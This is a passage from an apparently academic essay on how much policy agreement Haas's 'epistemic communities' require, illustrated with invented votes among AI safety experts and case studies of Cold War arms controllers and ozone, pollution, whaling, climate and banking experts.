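| Proposal (invented votes) | 7 experts, without the national lead faction | Original 10 experts | 12 experts, with two more opponents |
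|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an AI catastrophe | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Testing rule | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Conditional halt | 100% | 70% | 58% |
| Immediate ban | 57% | 40% | 33% |

If the group has seven experts, all of them support the conditional halt and a majority support even the ban. If it has 12, support for the testing rule is below the 80 per cent threshold. The four experts who want a pause agree on everything when counted alone. A researcher could produce almost any result by choosing members according to how they vote, so she should settle the membership before counting votes, based on expertise and beliefs. For the same reason, Adler and Haas advise specifying a community's beliefs before it enters policy debates.

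Support can also be counted either for each measure separately or for the whole list. In the example, everyone who supports the ban also supports the two milder measures, so four experts support all three. Suppose instead that eight of ten experts support each of three measures, but a different pair objects to each one. Six experts then object to one measure each, leaving four who support the whole list. With five measures and a different pair objecting to each, nobody supports the whole list, even though every measure has 80 per cent support. An instrument reading that requires members to back an identical list is therefore much harder to satisfy than one that requires broad support for each measure.

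Haas gave no threshold, and any particular percentage is a convention. Cross argues that epistemic communities vary in strength with their internal cohesion, rather than simply existing or not. On this view, a researcher should report how much members agree instead of deciding whether the group qualifies. Cross also thinks that strong social ties can help members overcome an initial disagreement on substance, so a single vote may understate how united a group will become. However, measuring cohesion does not establish where membership ends, and someone who wants to know whether a divided field is one community or three still needs a cut-off.

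### Opposition, low priority and no opinion

The three experts who did not vote for the conditional halt may have had different reasons. The first might oppose it because she thinks a rival country would overtake hers. The second might have no objection but prefer to work on limiting exports of advanced chips. The third might study computer security and have never formed a view on the halt.

A survey whose only question is "Do you support a conditional halt?" could record all three as not in favour, although only one of them opposes it. If the question made clear that experts could support a halt without considering it a priority, the second expert would probably say yes, and support would reach eight of ten, meeting the 80 per cent threshold. Leaving out the expert with no opinion would then raise support to eight of nine, or 89 per cent.

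The opposite problem arises if a survey asks for each expert's first choice among the three instruments. The four who want a pause would probably choose the ban, the three who favour conditional scaling would choose the conditional halt, and the two in the national lead faction who support the testing rule would choose that rule. The tenth expert supports none of them. No instrument would have a majority, although nine of the ten experts support the testing rule.

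These differences matter for Haas's criterion because they involve different levels of agreement. Experts who rank the same measures differently disagree about the programme but could still share an approach and a list of instruments. Outright opposition is more serious, particularly if it comes from a different view of what causes the danger. It is also closer to what Haas meant when he wrote that members avoid policies based on explanations they do not accept. Having no opinion is normal in a field with many specialisms, and the computer security expert may be content to leave the question to colleagues who study it.

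## What the nuclear arms controllers agreed on

Emanuel Adler's study of American nuclear arms controllers is the most useful case in Haas's special issue for judging how far members of an epistemic community must agree, because the arms controllers disagreed about what their own policy should lead to. They were physicists, economists and political scientists who worked in universities, on government advisory committees and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Adler argues that their theories shaped what American leaders expected of nuclear weapons, spread to the Soviet Union, and became the basis of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against incoming missiles.

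Adler restates Haas's definition with two small changes. He calls the fourth criterion "a common policy project", which sounds stricter and is close to a phrase Haas used only in a footnote. He also allows the network to consist of "individuals or groups", which is looser because a community of groups can contain factions that keep their own views, as the arms controllers' community did.

### Strategists and scientists

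Adler divides the community into two subgroups. The strategists, including the economist Thomas Schelling, thought disarmament was futile. They expected nuclear weapons to be permanent and wanted to make deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening retaliation) less likely to fail. In 1969 Schelling told a congressional committee that the prospects for negotiation were now serious and businesslike, unlike the "fantasy and pretense" about complete disarmament at the start of the decade.

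The scientists preferred disarmament but accepted deterrence during a transition of unknown length. Adler notes that they agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser, was one of them.

Both groups therefore thought the United States needed arms control soon, but they disagreed about whether disarmament would ever be possible. Suppose each superpower kept its bombers on open airfields, where a surprise attack could destroy them. A strategist and a scientist would both recommend moving to weapons that could survive such an attack, such as missiles in submarines. The strategist might then be satisfied, but the scientist would want to start negotiating deep cuts.

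The two groups agreed at some of the five levels of policy agreement. They shared the aim of avoiding nuclear war, the approach of combining secure deterrence with negotiated limits, and the first steps of a programme, but not its last step. A group divided in this way can still act together for years, and AI safety researchers may be divided similarly.

### How a war that nobody wanted could start

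The strategists and scientists shared two causal beliefs. The first was that crisis instability could cause a nuclear war that neither government wanted. If the side that strikes first has a large advantage, a government that expects an attack has a reason to attack first, and its preparations give the other side the same reason. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

For example, suppose a government assigns a loss of 0 to continued peace, 50 to striking first and 100 to being struck first (the numbers are invented). If it thinks there is a probability *p* that the enemy is about to attack, waiting has an expected loss of 100*p*. Striking first has the smaller expected loss whenever *p* is above one half, even though the government would much rather have peace. If the enemy moves its missiles into submarines, most would survive a first strike and could be used to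 retaliate, so the loss from striking first might rise to 95. The government would then have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking made sense.

In general, striking first has the lower expected loss if *p* is greater than (*F* − *P*) / (*S* − *P*), where *F* is the loss from striking first, *S* the loss from being struck first and *P* the loss from peace. Three decades later, the political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed the theory in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991). He observed that arms controllers had concentrated on the advantage of striking first and the perceived likelihood of war, and had left out how well governments expected to do if peace lasted. A government that expected to lose ground steadily might put the loss from peace at 30 instead of 0. In the first example, it would then strike if it thought the probability of being struck first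 was above 29 per cent.

This theory implies that Americans are safer if Soviet missiles can survive an American attack. Jervis rarely found this stated in the early arms control literature. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes, most senior military officers thought the theory odd because it seemed to imply that the United States should not aim at Soviet missiles or defend its own cities.

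The arms controllers also agreed that neither side could gain superiority by technical means, because its opponent would answer each new weapon. While directing the staff of the Gaither study, a 1957 review of American defences, Wiesner concluded that a major nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people however much the United States spent on defence, as long as the Soviet Union was prepared to match American efforts. In 1964 he and the physicist Herbert York published an article arguing that the arms race had no technical solution. Paul Nitze, then a senior defence official, called it "outrageous".

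Together, the two beliefs made a case against missile defence. A modest system could not stop a full Soviet attack, but it might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. In the first example, this could reduce the loss from striking first from 50 to 20, so a government would strike if it put the chance of being attacked above 20 per cent. The Soviet Union would also build more missiles in response, leaving both countries poorer and no safer.

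### Levels of agreement from 1958 to 1972

Adler traces the policy enterprise from a failed conference in 1958 to the ABM Treaty. He does not sort agreement into levels, so the table is an interpretation of the events.

| Date | Event | Most specific level of agreement | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Surprise Attack Conference | Aim, with an approach taking shape | What to limit and how to inspect it |
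| 1960 | *Daedalus* issue on arms control | Approach | Which measures to take first |
| 1963 | Hotline and partial test ban | Instrument | Whether these were steps to disarmament |
| 1969 | Campaign against missile defence | Instrument, with some dissent | A complete ban or a low limit |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty | Instrument | The number of sites, and disarmament |

The Surprise Attack Conference brought experts from ten countries to Geneva in late 1958. The Western delegates treated surprise attack as a technical problem, and the strategist Johan Holst later observed that they often expected to convince the Eastern delegates by logical argument. The Soviet side wanted to discuss political measures, and the conference ended without agreement. The Americans gained a way of analysing the problem more than a list of measures to solve it.

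By 1960 the arms controllers had an approach, which they presented in *Arms Control*, a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Wiesner wrote the foreword, and Donald Brennan, a mathematician, wrote the opening article. Jervis reduces the new theory to two postulates: hostile states almost always have some military interests in common, and arms control is part of security policy rather than an alternative to it. Neither specifies a particular arms control measure. An enlarged edition of the issue came out early in 1961 and sold all 20,000 copies of its first printing, which was unprecedented for such a specialised work.

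Not everyone who wrote for the issue belonged to the community. Herman Kahn and Edward Teller, who were in the rival camp, contributed, as did the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who argued for unilateral disarmament.

Several arms controllers joined or advised the Kennedy administration. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union then set up a direct communications link, the hotline, and signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The hotline is weak evidence of a distinctive enterprise, since even people who wanted military superiority had little reason to oppose it. The test ban was more divisive, with Teller testifying against it and the peace organisation SANE campaigning for it. Adler describes SANE as having a radically different vision of peace from the arms controllers, although it sometimes helped them. Supporting one of the arms controllers'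 measures therefore did not make someone an arms controller.

The arms controllers came closest to a united position on missile defence. In early 1964 the physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann took a paper on missile defence and the arms race to the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament. That November the Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be a missile defence system. American experts continued the discussion with Soviet colleagues in a study group that first met in 1965 and lasted ten years.

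The Johnson administration planned a light national missile defence called Sentinel, with 17 sites. In 1969 President Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos. Arms controllers criticised missile defence in testimony to Congress and, according to Wilson's history of the community, *Insiders and outsiders* (2014), rallied alongside residents near the planned sites. Kahn complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who usually spoke in public or advised the government part-time on defence opposed ABM systems. His figure was an opponent's estimate rather than a survey result, and it covered more people than Adler's community, but it still suggests very broad, though not unanimous, agreement on one policy instrument. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over Safeguard's first phase, and the vice-president's casting vote saved it.

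The 1972 treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, later reduced to one. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, reports that officials who wanted to stabilise deterrence argued repeatedly for a complete ban, partly because it would be easier to verify. The limit of two came from domestic politics. Congress had authorised only two sites, and Defense Department leaders wanted to hold the Soviet Union to the same level. The arms controllers had agreed on using a treaty to limit ABMs, but politicians and officials largely chose how many sites it would allow.

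### The camp that wanted superiority

Teller, Kahn and Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at RAND, also wanted to avoid nuclear war. They thought it would be less likely if the United States had superior forces, including the means to destroy Soviet weapons and protect American cities.

This strategy rested on a different view of what causes wars. Jervis contrasts two theories. The first draws on one reading of 1914, in which threats and military preparations drove frightened governments into a war they could have avoided. The second draws on the failure of British conciliation to stop Germany in 1939. People who have 1939 in mind will worry most about an aggressor who doubts that its victim will fight. A threat to fight is easier to believe if the country making it could survive the war, which is a reason to build missile defences.

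The dispute was especially important for Western Europe, which the United States had promised to defend. If both superpowers knew that a nuclear exchange would be suicidal, the Soviet Union might doubt that promise. The strategist Colin Gray concluded that the United States could not accept the kind of crisis stability that ruled out using nuclear weapons first. Jervis replied that a limited war could escalate without anyone intending it and that fear of this would deter an invasion. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a Soviet officer shot down an American spy plane against Moscow's wishes.

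The two camps shared an aim, and both analysed nuclear strategy and advised officials, so the aim and practice readings would each make them one community. Adler treats them as separate communities, with forerunners in two books from 1946. In *The Absolute Weapon*, Bernard Brodie argued that the chief purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars. In *There Will Be No Time*, William Borden expected that countries could still win a nuclear war by attacking military targets. The approach reading separates the camps as Adler does, because one wanted mutual restraint and the other wanted superiority.

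This does not prove that the fourth criterion requires a shared approach, because the camps also had different causal beliefs, and the second criterion might be enough to separate them. But they differed less clearly in their causal beliefs than in policy. Wohlstetter's RAND studies of how a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles had made the whole field preoccupied with vulnerability, so he can hardly have dismissed crisis instability. Jervis also found a heavy overlap between arms controllers and deterrence theorists. Schelling was both, and he stressed reassurance when he wrote about arms control and resolve when he wrote about deterrence.

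If people in both camps accepted that war could start in either way, and differed mainly over which danger was greater, their causal beliefs are a poor guide to which camp they belonged to. Their attitude to superiority is a better guide, which gives some support to the approach reading.

### Donald Brennan and missile defence

Brennan, who had written the opening article of the 1960 issue and edited the book that grew out of it, changed sides over missile defence. Time's report on the debate, *The ABM*, named him among the strategists who argued for deploying Sentinel. It also described him as a founder and former president of the Hudson Institute, a research centre that Kahn had helped set up, so his colleagues may have influenced him.

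Brennan wanted to go much further than Safeguard. He thought a defence should save lives, and objected that Safeguard would protect missiles used to threaten Soviet civilians. He proposed that both superpowers build large systems to protect their populations instead of adding offensive missiles. He expected the Soviet Union to agree, because it had long been more interested in defence than offence.

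Besides the aim of avoiding nuclear war, Brennan therefore kept Jervis's first postulate, that the superpowers had military interests in common and should restrain part of the arms race together. Maurer places him among theorists who wanted to use arms control to limit Soviet military advantage, but Brennan's plan to protect both populations does not fit that description well. He rejected the belief that leaving cities open to attack made war less likely, and so also rejected the case for restricting missile defences.

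His departure could mean that opposition to missile defence had become a test of membership, as the instrument reading would require. The strategists and scientists had stayed together despite disagreeing about disarmament, a far larger question than whether to build one type of weapon. Their opposition to Safeguard also went beyond what their theory strictly required. A system that protected only missile silos would help the missiles survive a first strike, which should make a crisis more stable. One reason to oppose it anyway was that it might be expanded, and Maurer reports that many in the defence establishment did see it as a first step towards a more capable system.

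However, Brennan disagreed with his former colleagues about the reasoning behind the restrictions as well as the restrictions themselves, so Haas's second criterion, shared causal beliefs, is enough to explain why he no longer belonged. A clearer test case would be someone who accepted the theory of crisis stability but still wanted missile defences, perhaps to trade them away in negotiations. If the arms controllers had treated such a person as an outsider, membership would have depended on support for the restrictions themselves.

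Brennan may also have changed his mind less than his move suggests. The early literature rarely said that Americans should want Soviet missiles to be safe, so he could help found the field in 1960 without accepting that belief, which later became central to the ABM dispute.

In March 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published a well-known article against missile defence in *Scientific American*. According to *Strange Stability*, Matias's (2026) essay on the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, they had first submitted a draft supporting missile defence, and the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it. Leading scientists could evidently still favour missile defence shortly before the public campaign against it. By 1969 a person's view of missile defence was a fairly reliable sign of which camp they were in, but there is little evidence that it was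 a condition of membership.

### Later histories of the arms controllers

Wilson's research makes the community look less united than it does in Adler's account. His 2014 history describes early arms control as local and contingent, arising from a mix of disarmament advocates and deterrence theorists. They did not all mean the same thing by "stability", the field's central concept. According to the abstract of his talk at Stanford University, CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability* (2014), strategic analysts preferred a static balance of deterrence, while Wiesner, whose background was in control systems, wanted comprehensive agreements that would correct the arms race through continual feedback, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature.

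According to Adler, the two groups disagreed mainly about the distant future. If Wilson is right, they also wanted different kinds of arms control at the time, and in 1960 they shared an approach only in broad terms.

Maurer's history raises the separate problem of how much the ABM Treaty reveals about the community's influence. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that the United States could build far better missile defences than the Soviet Union. They accepted limits because Congress would not pay for a large system, and a treaty would hold the Soviet Union back in the meantime. Like-minded officials also secured the right to continue research and some testing, and a clause allowing either country to withdraw. In the 1980s, supporters of disarmament came to value the treaty for their own reasons. The United States announced its withdrawal in 2001.

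The treaty was what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, among people who wanted different things from it. Adler may still be right that the arms controllers supplied the idea, but signing the treaty does not show that the government accepted their causal beliefs.

Wilson has since also questioned the experts' independence. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he said that American strategists talked about protecting retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability, and then applied the theory flexibly, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. Many of them represented military research organisations, including successful weapons contractors, and they put great effort into arguing that disarmament was unrealistic because nobody could verify it and the first country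 to rearm would have a dangerous advantage. Wilson points out that this argument suited their organisations. Matias reports that Bethe and Garwin had contracts with weapons makers at the time of their article.

Haas expected the shared beliefs of an epistemic community to offset its members' institutional interests, so these ties count against the arms controllers. The ties do not prove that the beliefs were insincere, and some contractors stood to lose business if the government did not deploy missile defences. But Wilson also describes what the experts agreed on differently, as a "doctrine of development without deployment". On this view, the arms controllers consistently favoured more research on new weapons, even when they opposed deploying a particular one. The ABM Treaty fits this doctrine because it restricted deployment but allowed research. Strategists and scientists could both accept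 the doctrine, whatever they thought about disarmament, and it was a more definite policy than the general commitment to arms control that Adler describes.

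## What ozone, pollution and whaling scientists agreed on

Scientists who advised governments on the ozone layer, Mediterranean pollution and whaling usually agreed on a direction for policy, and sometimes on a type of measure, but rarely on numbers and dates. Their agreement was this general even though they could take measurements, while the arms controllers had to reason about a nuclear war that had never happened.

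### Ozone scientists before the Montreal Protocol

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), his case study for the special issue, Haas argues that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers influenced the timing and strictness of CFC controls. In his view, the community's most important achievement was influencing the US government and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs.

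*The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the members based on Haas's account, lists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, the chemists who proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone. It also lists Robert Watson of NASA and Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey, whose team reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Two other members, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, were senior officials at the US State Department. Their jobs included negotiating a treaty, so they had to take positions on numbers that a chemist could avoid.

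The members believed that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, but they could not easily work out how much ozone the world would lose. At least 240 chemical reactions and light-driven processes take place in the upper atmosphere, and Haas notes that most models used about 150 of them or fewer. The results also depended on guesses about how fast CFC emissions would grow. If they grew by 2.5 per cent a year instead of 1.2 per cent, the projected harm to public health was 90 per cent greater. Over a century, growth of 1.2 per cent multiplies emissions by about 3.3, and growth of 2.5 per cent multiplies them by about 11.8. Two chemists could therefore accept the same chemistry and still disagree about how large a cut the world needed, because one expected faster growth in demand for products such as refrigerators.

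Maureen Christie describes the ozone story as a series of changes in scientific consensus. She quotes a judgement that in 1978 scientists agreed only that CFCs were a potentially serious but unconfirmed danger. By the time governments decided to phase CFCs out completely, scientific opinion overwhelmingly supported the decision.

Rowland called for regulation before this consensus formed. According to Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, he at first wanted governments to ban CFCs only in spray cans, and he called for a complete ban once scientists had found the ozone hole. In the 1970s and early 1980s, many of his colleagues considered him an extremist. Grundmann concludes that at this stage there was, strictly speaking, no epistemic community on ozone, only a few "advocacy scientists", such as Rowland, Molina and later the meteorologist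 Paul Crutzen, who combined scientific judgements with political demands.

Watson did more to unite scientists on the evidence. In the early 1980s there were six reports on ozone, commissioned by bodies such as NASA, the European Community and the British government. Watson saw that industry was paying more attention to their differences than to what they had in common. He led scientists in writing a single international assessment, which came out in 1986. It gave governments one account of the state of knowledge but did not commit the scientists who wrote it to any particular cut.

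There is only weak evidence that members agreed before Montreal on the size and timing of cuts. Haas found that they influenced both, but they could have done so while disagreeing with each other. A member who wanted a total ban, one who wanted an 80 per cent cut and one who wanted a freeze followed by a review would all push a reluctant government in the same direction. At a 1987 meeting organised by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), scientists compared what their models predicted under various strategies for controlling CFCs, which they could do without all preferring the same strategy.

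The proposed cuts also changed quickly. In February 1987 Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the negotiations, thought a cut of 10 to 20 per cent was the most the world could manage in the next decade. The treaty that governments signed in September went much further and required them to halve CFC use. In October Michael McElroy, a Harvard scientist whom the chart lists as a member, told Congress that "immediate additional cuts" were needed. He cited changes over Antarctica, whose cause scientists still disagreed about when governments signed the treaty. If McElroy and his colleagues ever agreed that halving CFC use was enough, their agreement lasted only a few weeks.

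Before Montreal, the members seem to have agreed that governments should impose international limits on CFCs soon, without waiting for certainty. This is an approach with a near-term direction. Broad support for a complete phase-out, which is an instrument, came later. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency called for a total ban in September 1988, and 93 countries agreed to one in June 1990.

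Haas's wording in the ozone article is consistent with this. In a passage that Grundmann quotes, Haas defines an epistemic community as specialists who share beliefs, values and tests of validity, and who "pursue common policy goals". That phrase replaces the "common policy enterprise" of his *Introduction*, and people can have common goals without a common schedule. However, Haas based the article partly on more than 35 interviews from 1988 to 1990, after the treaty had been signed, and people who have just won a campaign may remember being more united than they were.

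The members probably had a clearer idea of what they were against. Haas reports great tension between the community and its opponents, which he attributes to the opponents' inability to grasp the complexities of the research. A scientist who worked with an NGO told him the opponents were like "Martians" with different values.

### Litfin's objection

The political scientist Karen Litfin challenged this account in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). According to Hughes's *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* (2024), Litfin accepted that scientists had helped to frame the problem at the start. But many of them were reluctant to make value judgements about what governments should do with their research. Because many took no position on policy, agreement on the science did not bring agreement on policy.

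Litfin also argued that once scientists publish their findings, they lose control of them, and anyone can use them to support a case. For example, a manufacturer could cite a model that predicted a small loss of ozone over 50 years as a reason to wait for better data, and an environmental group could cite the same model as a reason to act before the loss grew. Litfin thought that the most influential people were often "knowledge brokers", who interpret research for policymakers, and that their interpretations mattered more than the facts. In her view, people used ozone research as new material in existing political conflicts, and it did not make those conflicts more rational.

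One could reply that Haas had already included some of the brokers. Benedick and Negroponte were not scientists, and they interpreted research for other governments as part of their work. Rowland and Molina were scientists who were willing to recommend policies. Since the communities Haas had in mind were small, he did not need most atmospheric scientists to take a position.

This reply makes the agreement less impressive, though. A researcher who counts officials and scientists as members because they campaigned for regulation will find that the members favoured regulation. To avoid this, she would have to identify members by their expertise and beliefs and then check what they recommended, and on Litfin's account many of them recommended nothing.

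Litfin's objection is strongest against the idea that scientific agreement produces a policy by itself. Haas did not go that far, since he held that policy choices remain political. *Science backs the politically correct*, India Environment Portal's review of Litfin's book, concludes more modestly that the epistemic community approach gives only a partial picture of the ozone negotiations. That seems fair, since the small group of scientists and officials who shared an approach were not representative of everyone who accepted the chemistry.

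### The Mediterranean ecologists and their allies

Haas developed his ideas in earlier work on pollution in the Mediterranean. The countries around the sea adopted a joint action plan in 1975, a convention in 1976 and a protocol on pollution from land in 1980, although some were hostile to one another. Hughes says that Haas wanted to explain why states cooperate on the environment when they disagree about who should pay and have no guarantee that the costs will fall equally. Haas argued that a community of ecologists, working with UNEP officials, had gained influence inside governments and persuaded them to pursue new objectives.

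The ecologists saw the sea as a single system that many kinds of pollution were damaging together. Governments had at first worried mostly about oil from ships, but the ecologists also wanted controls on sewage, factory waste and farm chemicals, much of which reached the sea through rivers. Anyone who accepted this view had a reason to support broad controls, because stopping one pollutant would not save a system that others were still harming.

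This was an agreement on approach. The 1980 protocol divided pollutants into those governments should eliminate and those they should limit, but left most of the numerical standards for later. A treaty also does not always fully reflect what its expert supporters wanted, as the ABM Treaty showed. Some ecologists may have preferred strict standards from the beginning and accepted the protocol as the best they could get.

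The community needed allies. *Saving the Mediterranean* describes how UNEP built an international network with only six to eight people working on the sea. The ecologists also had the support of the natural scientists, whom Haas counted as allies rather than members. A chemist who studied mercury in fish, for example, might support the ecologists' plan to monitor mercury and restrict its use without believing that the sea as a whole needed protection. The ecologists could not rely on her in an argument about sewage. SANE was an ally of the arms controllers in the same limited way.

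The Mediterranean ecologists may not fully fit Haas's concept. In a footnote to the 1992 article, Haas lists his own book among earlier studies of "epistemic-like" communities, but elsewhere in the article he calls the ecologists an epistemic community. He does not explain the difference. He may have meant only that he wrote the book before settling on his definition.

### Whale scientists, whalers and environmentalists

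Whaling companies agreed among themselves to limit their Antarctic catches in the 1930s, and governments followed with treaties. *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (Gambell, 1993) treats the 1946 whaling convention as the culmination of these efforts. The convention created the International Whaling Commission, where member governments vote on the rules. *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (Peterson, 1992) identifies three groups that competed to influence those governments.

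The industry managers wanted to keep their fleets profitable. From 1950 to 1963, a blue whale was worth an average of $3,675 to its catcher if the company sold only the oil, and $11,250 if it also sold the meat. The environmentalists organised boycotts and steered small boats between harpooners and whales. Some were conservationists, who wanted whale species to survive, and others were preservationists, who opposed killing any whales.

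The cetologists, who formed the epistemic community, wanted to know how many whales people could catch without reducing the population. Their central causal belief was that this number depends on the size of the stock, which is a population that breeds and lives largely apart from others. In the simplest version of the theory, a stock grows each year by *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*), where *N* is the number of whales, *K* is the most that the sea can support and *r* is the growth rate when whales are scarce.

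Suppose the sea can support 100,000 whales and *r*, the yearly growth rate of a very small stock, is 4 per cent (both numbers are invented). A stock of 50,000 grows by 1,000 a year, so whalers can take 1,000 a year without shrinking it, which is the maximum sustainable yield. A stock of 10,000 grows by only 360 a year, so the same catch would soon destroy it. If *r* is really 2 per cent, even the stock of 50,000 grows by only 500 a year. Two cetologists who want to limit catches to the sustainable yield can therefore recommend quite different limits if they disagree about *r* or the size of the stock.

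For years the cetologists had little quantitative data. John Gulland, a fisheries expert whom Peterson quotes, recalled that in 1955 there were virtually no quantitative studies of whale stocks. The commission set a quota for the Antarctic. Each factory ship or land station reported its weekly catch to a bureau in Norway, which closed the season once the total reached the limit. But a quota protects whales only if it is low enough, and the managers had more influence on policy than the cetologists.

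Peterson finds that the cetologists shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Trained cetologists represented the United States on the commission until 1970, which gave them a direct route into American policy for part of this time. In 1974 the commission adopted stricter procedures that classified whale stocks by condition and protected the most depleted from commercial whaling.

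As a group, the cetologists backed catch limits based on the state of each stock, but not a moratorium on all commercial whaling. In 1972 a United Nations conference on the environment called for a ten-year moratorium. The commission's scientific committee advised that a blanket ban had no scientific justification, because stocks differed and each needed its own limit. By the time the commission adopted a moratorium in 1982, the scientists had split, and some supported it. But Peterson thinks the cetologists retained enough influence to prevent the most preservationist policies in the years that followed.

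*Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) gives a similar account. According to the paper, better scientific advice helped make the commission more concerned with conservation. But after the environmental movement gained control, the dispute became about values, and the commission gave little attention to scientific advice even though the advice had become more sophisticated.

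The moratorium set the catch limit for every stock at zero, so it formally used the same instrument the cetologists favored. But many of its supporters wanted to end commercial whaling, while the cetologists' method assumed that whaling could continue where stocks were healthy. The managers had also accepted catch limits, provided that they were generous. The cetologists therefore differed from both groups in why they wanted catch limits and how they calculated them, rather than in whether they supported them.

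### Climate scientists as a disputed case

Researchers disagree about whether climate scientists formed an epistemic community. Cross cites a 2001 article by Clair Gough and Simon Shackley, *The respectable politics of climate change*, which applied the concept to climate policy and also dealt with campaign groups. Hughes reports that the political scientist Matthew Paterson thought an epistemic community had made climate change an international issue. Paterson saw it "at its most organised" in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to assess the research. Haas was sceptical because governments elected the panel's chair and could keep its scientists "on a tight leash".

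The policies that climate conferences backed became more specific as more officials and campaigners took part. At Villach in Austria in 1985, 89 participants from 29 countries confirmed that the world was warming and concluded that government policies could greatly affect how fast and how far. According to research by Wendy Franz that Hughes cites, many scientists there did not want to turn the science into policy options because they feared losing their scientific authority. Two years later, a workshop at Bellagio in Italy brought in environment ministry officials and campaigners. Participants suggested limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade and cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 66 per cent. In 1988 a conference in Toronto, with 341 delegates including heads of government, called on rich countries to cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2005.

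These figures are settings, but they are poor evidence that climate scientists agreed on one. The group that chose them was more political than the one at Villach and made up of different people, and the proposed cut fell from 66 to 20 per cent in about a year. The two figures may also have had different purposes. Scientists working with the IPCC calculated that emissions would have to fall by more than 60 per cent to stabilise the climate. Someone could accept that calculation and still recommend a 20 per cent cut as a realistic start.

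The IPCC made scientists more cautious about recommending policies. Grundmann regards it as an epistemic community that its founders created deliberately, and thinks it silenced the kind of advocate who had been so effective on ozone. In 1999, after the press obtained drafts of one IPCC report, the leaders of another working group advised their authors to say "no comment" if journalists asked about that group's draft. In Grundmann's account, the IPCC's members agreed about the climate but avoided jointly advocating any particular policy.

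Governments had similar difficulty moving from the science to a choice of measures. At talks in The Hague in 2000, the European Union and the United States both accepted that human activity was changing the climate and that they had to act. The talks failed because the two sides could not agree on how far countries should be able to meet their targets through carbon trading and planting forests. Environmentalists were divided over the same question.

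Haas also gave reasons why climate policy would be difficult even if experts were united, including the high cost of cutting emissions and American resistance. These reasons concern the experts' influence rather than their level of agreement. Hughes argues that by the mid-1980s the climate community had defined the problem and proposed specific policies, which governments rejected for political and economic reasons.

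The table shows the most specific level of policy agreement that the evidence supports for each group.

| Case | Highest level of agreement | What members backed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, before the 1987 treaty | Approach | Early international limits on CFCs | The size and dates of cuts |
| Ozone, by 1990 | Instrument | A complete phase-out of CFCs | How fast to complete it |
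| Mediterranean pollution | Approach | Controls on many pollutants and sources | Most numerical standards |
| Whaling, early 1970s | Instrument | Catch limits for each stock | The right limit for some stocks |
| Climate, 1985 to 1988 (disputed) | Approach | Government action to slow warming | Targets and measures |

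## What economists, trade experts and central bankers agreed on

The environmental scientists rarely agreed on numbers, but in 1988 bank supervisors from 12 countries agreed that international banks must hold capital of at least 8 per cent against their risks. Yet the political scientist Ethan Kapstein, who studied the supervisors for Haas's special issue, did not argue that they were an epistemic community. Haas did count the experts on trade in services as one, though they left most details of policy open.

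### Epistemic and "epistemic-like" communities

Haas writes that the special issue covers five epistemic communities and two "epistemic-like" ones. He does not name the two in that sentence, but on the same page he sets apart Kapstein's banking regulators and a group of postwar economists studied by John Ikenberry, because both scholars discuss how these groups differ from the epistemic communities in the other cases. The five must then be the experts on nuclear arms control, ozone, whaling, trade in services and food aid.

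Haas applies the term "epistemic-like" to earlier studies of networks outside government that supplied information, shaped agendas and helped states define their interests. Epistemic communities do all of that too, so the term seems to mean that a group did similar work without clearly meeting the full definition. Haas does not define the term, however, or say which of his four criteria such a group fails.

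The label also weakens the main evidence for the instrument reading, which is Haas's remark about the Keynesians and their "concrete set of projects". In a footnote, Haas lists a study of Keynesian responses to the Great Depression among works on epistemic-like communities, and many of Ikenberry's economists were also Keynesians. Haas therefore did not clearly accept the Keynesians, his example of a community with concrete projects, as an epistemic community in either historical case.

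### Central bankers and the 8 per cent rule

A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that it does not have to repay, such as shareholders' money. This money absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The 1988 Basel Accord, an agreement among bank supervisors, requires banks to have capital in proportion to their assets, weighted by risk. A loan to a company counts in full, a home mortgage at half its value, and a loan to the government of a rich country not at all.

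Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to companies, $100 million to home buyers and $100 million to the US government. Its weighted assets are $100 million plus $50 million plus zero, or $150 million, so it needs at least 8 per cent of that, or $12 million, in capital. The accord gave banks until the end of 1992 to comply. Capital rules are an instrument, and the 8 per cent figure, the weights and the deadline are settings.

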